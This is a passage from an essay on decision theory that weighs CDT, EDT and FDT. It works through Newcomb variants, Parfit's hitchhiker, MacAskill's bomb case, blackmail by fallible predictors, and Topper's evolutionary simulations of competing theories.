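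A reader of Schwarz's post suggested a case with no predictor, which Schwarz then adapted. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote, and each votes to continue or to divert to the nearest airport. They have the same data and reason alike, except that there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case diverting is best. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If they disagree, one of them is probably affected, so she should vote to divert. Because all three pilots reason this way, the plane diverts on every flight, even when nothing is wrong. EDT recommends voting to continue, because each vote is evidence about the others. Schwarz found the case perplexing at first and noted that it would be relatively easy to set up. Nobody in this case rewards irrationality, so a causal decision theorist needs some other explanation of why the pilots do so badly.

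### When the agent can see the forecast's result

The wealth argument also applies to Gary Drescher's version of the problem, in which both boxes are transparent, but far fewer people accept it there. Carl and Eve, who follows EDT, would both take the extra $1,000 if they saw that box B was full. Carl would take it because his act can't remove the million, and Eve because her act is no evidence about money she can already see. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find box B empty. Fiona would leave the $1,000, so she nearly always finds box B full.

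Yudkowsky and Soares defend Fiona's choice by comparing it with Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent in the desert whose driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. There too, only FDT recommends handing over the $1,000 once she is safe. The two problems correspond step by step:

| | Transparent Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent sees** | Both boxes full | The city |
| **What she can give up** | The $1,000 in box A | $1,000 for the driver |
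| **What she gets if the forecast is that she will give it up** | $1,000,000 | Her life, worth $1,000,000 |
| **Expected value if she would give it up** | $990,010 | $989,010 |
| **Expected value if she would not** | $11,000 | $10,000 |

In the last two rows, dying in the desert has a value of zero. The figures for the boxes are $1,000 higher in both rows because the agent with the boxes starts with $1,000 available. The difference between giving up the $1,000 and keeping it is therefore $979,010 in each problem.

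Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains this, since one story draws attention to money left on a table and the other to a death in the desert. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. This is more than a difference in framing, because a hitchhiker who cares about keeping her word loses something by refusing, and even CDT may then recommend paying. The cases are equivalent only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing but the money and her survival, and it is much less obvious that such a hitchhiker should pay.

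They also argue from the value of information that a rational agent should never expect to do worse by learning something. Yet Eve would pay for a blindfold before entering the room with the transparent boxes. If the predictor knew about the blindfold, she would face the ordinary problem, and her expected payoff would rise from $11,000 to $990,000. A defender of EDT can answer that Eve loses money because the predictor knows she will see the boxes, not because she sees them. Similarly, someone open to threats may be better off if everyone knows that her telephone is broken.

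### The bomb in the left-hand box

In the transparent problem, a follower of FDT gives up $1,000 that she can see. In a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, she gives up her life. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her, planning to put a bomb in Left if and only if it forecast that she would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and nobody will forecast her choices again, so she can't gain a useful reputation.

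CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left because, if her function output Left, the simulation would have output Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. He thinks any decision theory should respect Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. If nobody is ever entirely certain of such things, he says, a similar principle could cover near-certainty. Fiona also violates the principle when she leaves $1,000 in a transparent box, but in that case she still gets a million.

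Demski replied that a choice should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees which case she is in. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, and that she takes Left whenever it is empty. A policy of taking Left even when she sees a bomb costs *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average, because she sees a bomb only if the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore cheaper unless *D* is above 10²⁶. People routinely accept far greater risks of death to save $100. Demski compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who was right to take a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, even though she has just lost it.

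The comparison fits an agent who chooses her policy before the predictor runs its simulation, and even Carl would choose Left at that point. But the gambler has no decision left to make after losing, whereas this agent can still pay $100 to avoid the bomb. The two sides disagree about whether she should still act on the odds she started with.

MacAskill thinks we should not judge choices by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose someone used to expect that she would prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her old probabilities, but she should obviously order hummus. Demski answered that this misapplies the test, which compares policies. The policy "order whichever I turn out to like" does better by her old probabilities than "always order avocado". Demski is right, so judging by earlier probabilities conflicts with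 common sense only when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. The sandwich example therefore doesn't refute him. But his answer doesn't make choosing Left in the bomb case any more attractive, because the payoffs there do depend on each other in this way.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill never says what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, as anyone would. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake, and that her response to the bomb had no bearing on the forecast. FDT therefore tells her to pay the $100, and the case is no longer a counterexample. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent cannot tell which of the two she is. Someone who cares only about herself will still choose Right, because the simulation is about to end anyway and only the real agent has anything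 to lose. The commenter added that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that picks the best policy by the agent's initial probabilities, cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considered that a real defect in a theory meant for human beings.

### Judging acts and judging agents

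MacAskill also thinks that "FDT gets the most utility" mixes several claims. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes compare the lifetime winnings of agents who follow each theory, sometimes the average from facing one problem repeatedly, and sometimes the expected payoff using probabilities they don't specify. He also distinguishes a standard of success from a method for meeting it. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules such as not bringing the queen out early. He sees CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, so if FDT is the best method for an agent to run, it is about a different question and doesn't compete with them.

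A causal decision theorist can answer both questions. MacAskill prefers global CDT, which evaluates everything, including acts, dispositions and rules, by whether it has the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act, even though it is best to be someone who cooperates, because others can often tell whether they are dealing with such a person. Similarly, it is best to be someone who pays the driver, but paying is a mistake. MacAskill sees no contradiction, since one verdict is about a person and the other is about an act.

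Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT), and that it would be strange if loving parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from their children. MacAskill answers that what parents should hope for depends on the world their daughter lives in. If her country burned followers of FDT at the stake, they would hope she followed any other theory. If they already knew what was in the boxes, they would hope she followed causal decision theory (CDT) and took both. No human could apply FDT, CDT or evidential decision theory from moment to moment, because the calculations would take years, so the best method for a daughter is probably a set of rough rules.

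Demski thought that one could avoid the trouble with limited brains by judging a decision algorithm's output for a given input instead of a whole method of deciding. He also held that the levels should agree, so that the best decision procedure follows the best policy and the best policy consists of the best acts. Global CDT is consistent but gives up that agreement, which is awkward for an agent with the disposition it recommends. She reaches the city and pays the driver, as the best kind of person would, but by her own theory she must conclude that she has just made a mistake, which a follower of FDT never has to conclude about herself.

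### A blackmailer who wants one dollar

Schwarz tests the wealth argument with a blackmail case. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Nobody else will learn how the agent responds, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. CDT recommends paying, whereas FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz finds FDT's recommendation absurd because the agent has already been threatened, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

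Yudkowsky and Soares count such refusals in FDT's favour. In their example, a blackmailer targets an agent only after forecasting that she will pay. The blackmailer then starts a program that will cost her $1,000,000 unless she sends $1,000 within a day. A perfect forecaster therefore blackmails Carl and Eve, who pay, but not Fiona, who would refuse.

A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that when the blackmailer is fallible, FDT's advice depends on the blackmailer's accuracy and the sums involved. Suppose that the blackmailer demands $1, that ruin costs $100,000, and that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse with probability ε and someone who would pay with probability 1 − ε. Refusing then costs an average of 100,000ε dollars, and paying costs an average of 1 − ε dollars. Refusing is cheaper only when ε is below 1 in 100,001, so FDT recommends paying all but the most accurate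 blackmailers. Schwarz accepted this, but his counterexample survives, because for any given demand FDT recommends accepting ruin if the blackmailer is accurate enough.

Which theory does better here depends on what one measures. Among people who have received the threat, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. But over their whole lives, FDT's followers may lose less because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz prefers the first kind of comparison, made over a wide range of decision problems regardless of how they arose, though he admits he can't prove it is the right test. He grants that an engineer who wanted a purely selfish agent to prosper in a world like ours might do well to make it follow FDT.

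But the engineer could instead change what the agent cares about. A proud agent who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse blackmail under CDT too. Schwarz also discusses a prisoner and her clone, who get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If she cared about her clone's years as much as her own, silence would be at least as good whatever the clone did. Their total would be two years instead of ten if the clone stayed silent, and ten either way if the clone confessed.

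A defender of FDT replied in print that changing the prisoner's goals replaces the problem instead of solving it. The defender argued that a decision theory should advise a selfish prisoner as she is, and that clones who follow FDT serve one year while those who follow CDT serve five. The defender also dismissed the blackmailed follower of FDT as irrelevant, because she would never be in that position. The point about goals is good. The point about blackmail would hold for a perfect forecaster, but Schwarz had specified a fallible one, so a few people who follow FDT do receive the threat and need advice.

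In one of Schwarz's cases, an agent knows that having a child would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She would much rather exist miserably than not exist. Suppose, for illustration, that a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life 90, and never having existed 0. If her decision function output "no children", her father might have had none, and she would not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child if the probability that he would have had none is above 10%. CDT recommends staying childless, since she already exists.

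Critics replied that the case gives the two daughters different problems, because the FDT daughter's father reasoned as she does and the CDT daughter's father did not. The defender of FDT therefore proposed a version in which every father follows the same theory as his child. In the FDT family, each generation exists and is miserable. In the CDT family, the father has no children, so the daughter never exists. Schwarz can accept this result and keep his verdict, because the revision does not give a daughter who is already alive a causal reason to have children. Another commenter thought the original story was incoherent, because the father would have had no reason to have a child unless his own existence was also in question. Schwarz answered that the daughter only needs reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and that this belief could be false.

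### A bet that the agent could have declined

Two-boxers can say that most of them never had a chance to get a million dollars. Critics of CDT have therefore looked for games in which the agent loses money that she could have kept by not playing. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published such a game in 2021. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game that a follower of CDT willingly plays round after round and loses every time. The game looks profitable to her because she ignores the fact that her opponent has used a model of her to predict her moves.

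A simple example shows how this can happen. A seller offers two sealed envelopes at $4 each, and Carl may buy one or neither. The seller forecasts his choice perfectly and has put $10 in each envelope it expects him not to buy. Let *a* be Carl's probability that the seller expects him to buy the left envelope, and *b* his probability that it expects him to buy the right one. The left envelope is worth 10(1 − *a*) dollars to him and the right one 10(1 − *b*). Since *a* and *b* cannot add up to more than 1, at least one envelope is worth $5 or more to him, so he buys one for $4 and finds it empty. Eve and Fiona both decline, because each expects any envelope she buys to be empty.

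Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related mistake in which Carl turns down a good offer. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death always forecasts the right city, someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot foresee how the coin will land, so using it would give Carl an even chance of surviving. Carl values survival at $1,000,000, but he declines the offer because he evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of his choice, and so he thinks he already has at least an even chance.

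Thinking longer does not help Carl avoid the loss, at least on Joyce's account of deliberation. As Carl leans towards the left envelope, he becomes more confident that it is empty and starts to prefer the right one. Joyce has proposed that this sort of deliberation should end with the agent indifferent between the acts still in play, which here means *a* = *b* = 0.5. Each envelope then seems to be worth $5, so Carl still buys.

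Carl does better if he can make a separate decision at the door. He can foresee that if he goes in, he will buy an envelope and it will be empty, so on causal grounds he stays out and saves $4. A causal decision theorist might conclude that Carl only needs to plan ahead. But Carl would then pay up to $4 at the door to avoid an offer that he would consider a bargain once inside, even if he learned nothing new in between.

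According to Schwarz, most causal decision theorists deny that CDT gives the wrong advice in Ahmed's version of the meeting with Death, and he agrees with them. They can say that one envelope always contained $10 and that Carl was in a position where any purchase would turn out badly. That is true, but it is a weaker defence than in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer facing an empty box had no way to leave with more than $1,000. Carl could have kept his $4 in every round, and he knew before buying that the envelopes he chose were always empty.

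### Letting the theories compete

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to replace arguments about rationality with a simulation of which theory spreads. Agents play a game 100 times per generation. The program then copies 1% of them and removes 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also assigns a random type to 0.1% of the population, so a type that has died out can return.

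The first game is a prisoner's dilemma between 10,000 agents, initially split equally among followers of FDT, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represent CDT. Players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. Followers of FDT cooperate only when the signal indicates that the other player also follows FDT. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game is 6.8 for FDT, 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. FDT then takes over the population.

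Topper then varied the signal's accuracy. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defect and do no better than the defectors. At about 65%, they begin to win. They also won in all six runs with random payoffs, and in a run where the defectors started with a large majority. Without the random changes of type, the defectors in that last case kept a majority of about nine to one.

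In the second game, 3,000 agents face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in box A, up to $10,000 in box B and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Followers of FDT have an expected payoff of $9,910, compared with $1,100 for followers of CDT. FDT spreads so fast that starting with everyone following CDT makes no difference after 200 generations. Topper also tried six runs with random prizes and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, and FDT quickly took over in three of them. In the other three, two-boxing could be the better policy, in which case FDT also recommends it.

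A causal decision theorist could have predicted all these results. The simulated predictor gives full boxes mainly to agents who would leave the $1,000, and the program copies whoever earns most, so one-boxers will multiply. Selection here acts on dispositions, and global CDT already favors the disposition to one-box. The simulation also doesn't reward FDT's reasoning as such, because a program with no decision theory would earn just as much in the prisoner's dilemma if it sent the same signal as FDT's followers and cooperated whenever it received that signal.

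In the third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of random guessers, followers of CDT and followers of FDT. In the first round, the followers of CDT guess 23.68 and the followers of FDT guess 21.05, which is exactly right. Over time the population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper programmed the followers of CDT to leave one another out when they estimate the average, and acknowledges that this makes them rather shallow. CDT does not require this, because an agent can expect others who think as she does to make the same guess without believing that her guess influences theirs. If the followers of CDT had included one another in their estimates, both groups would have correctly guessed 20 in the first round.
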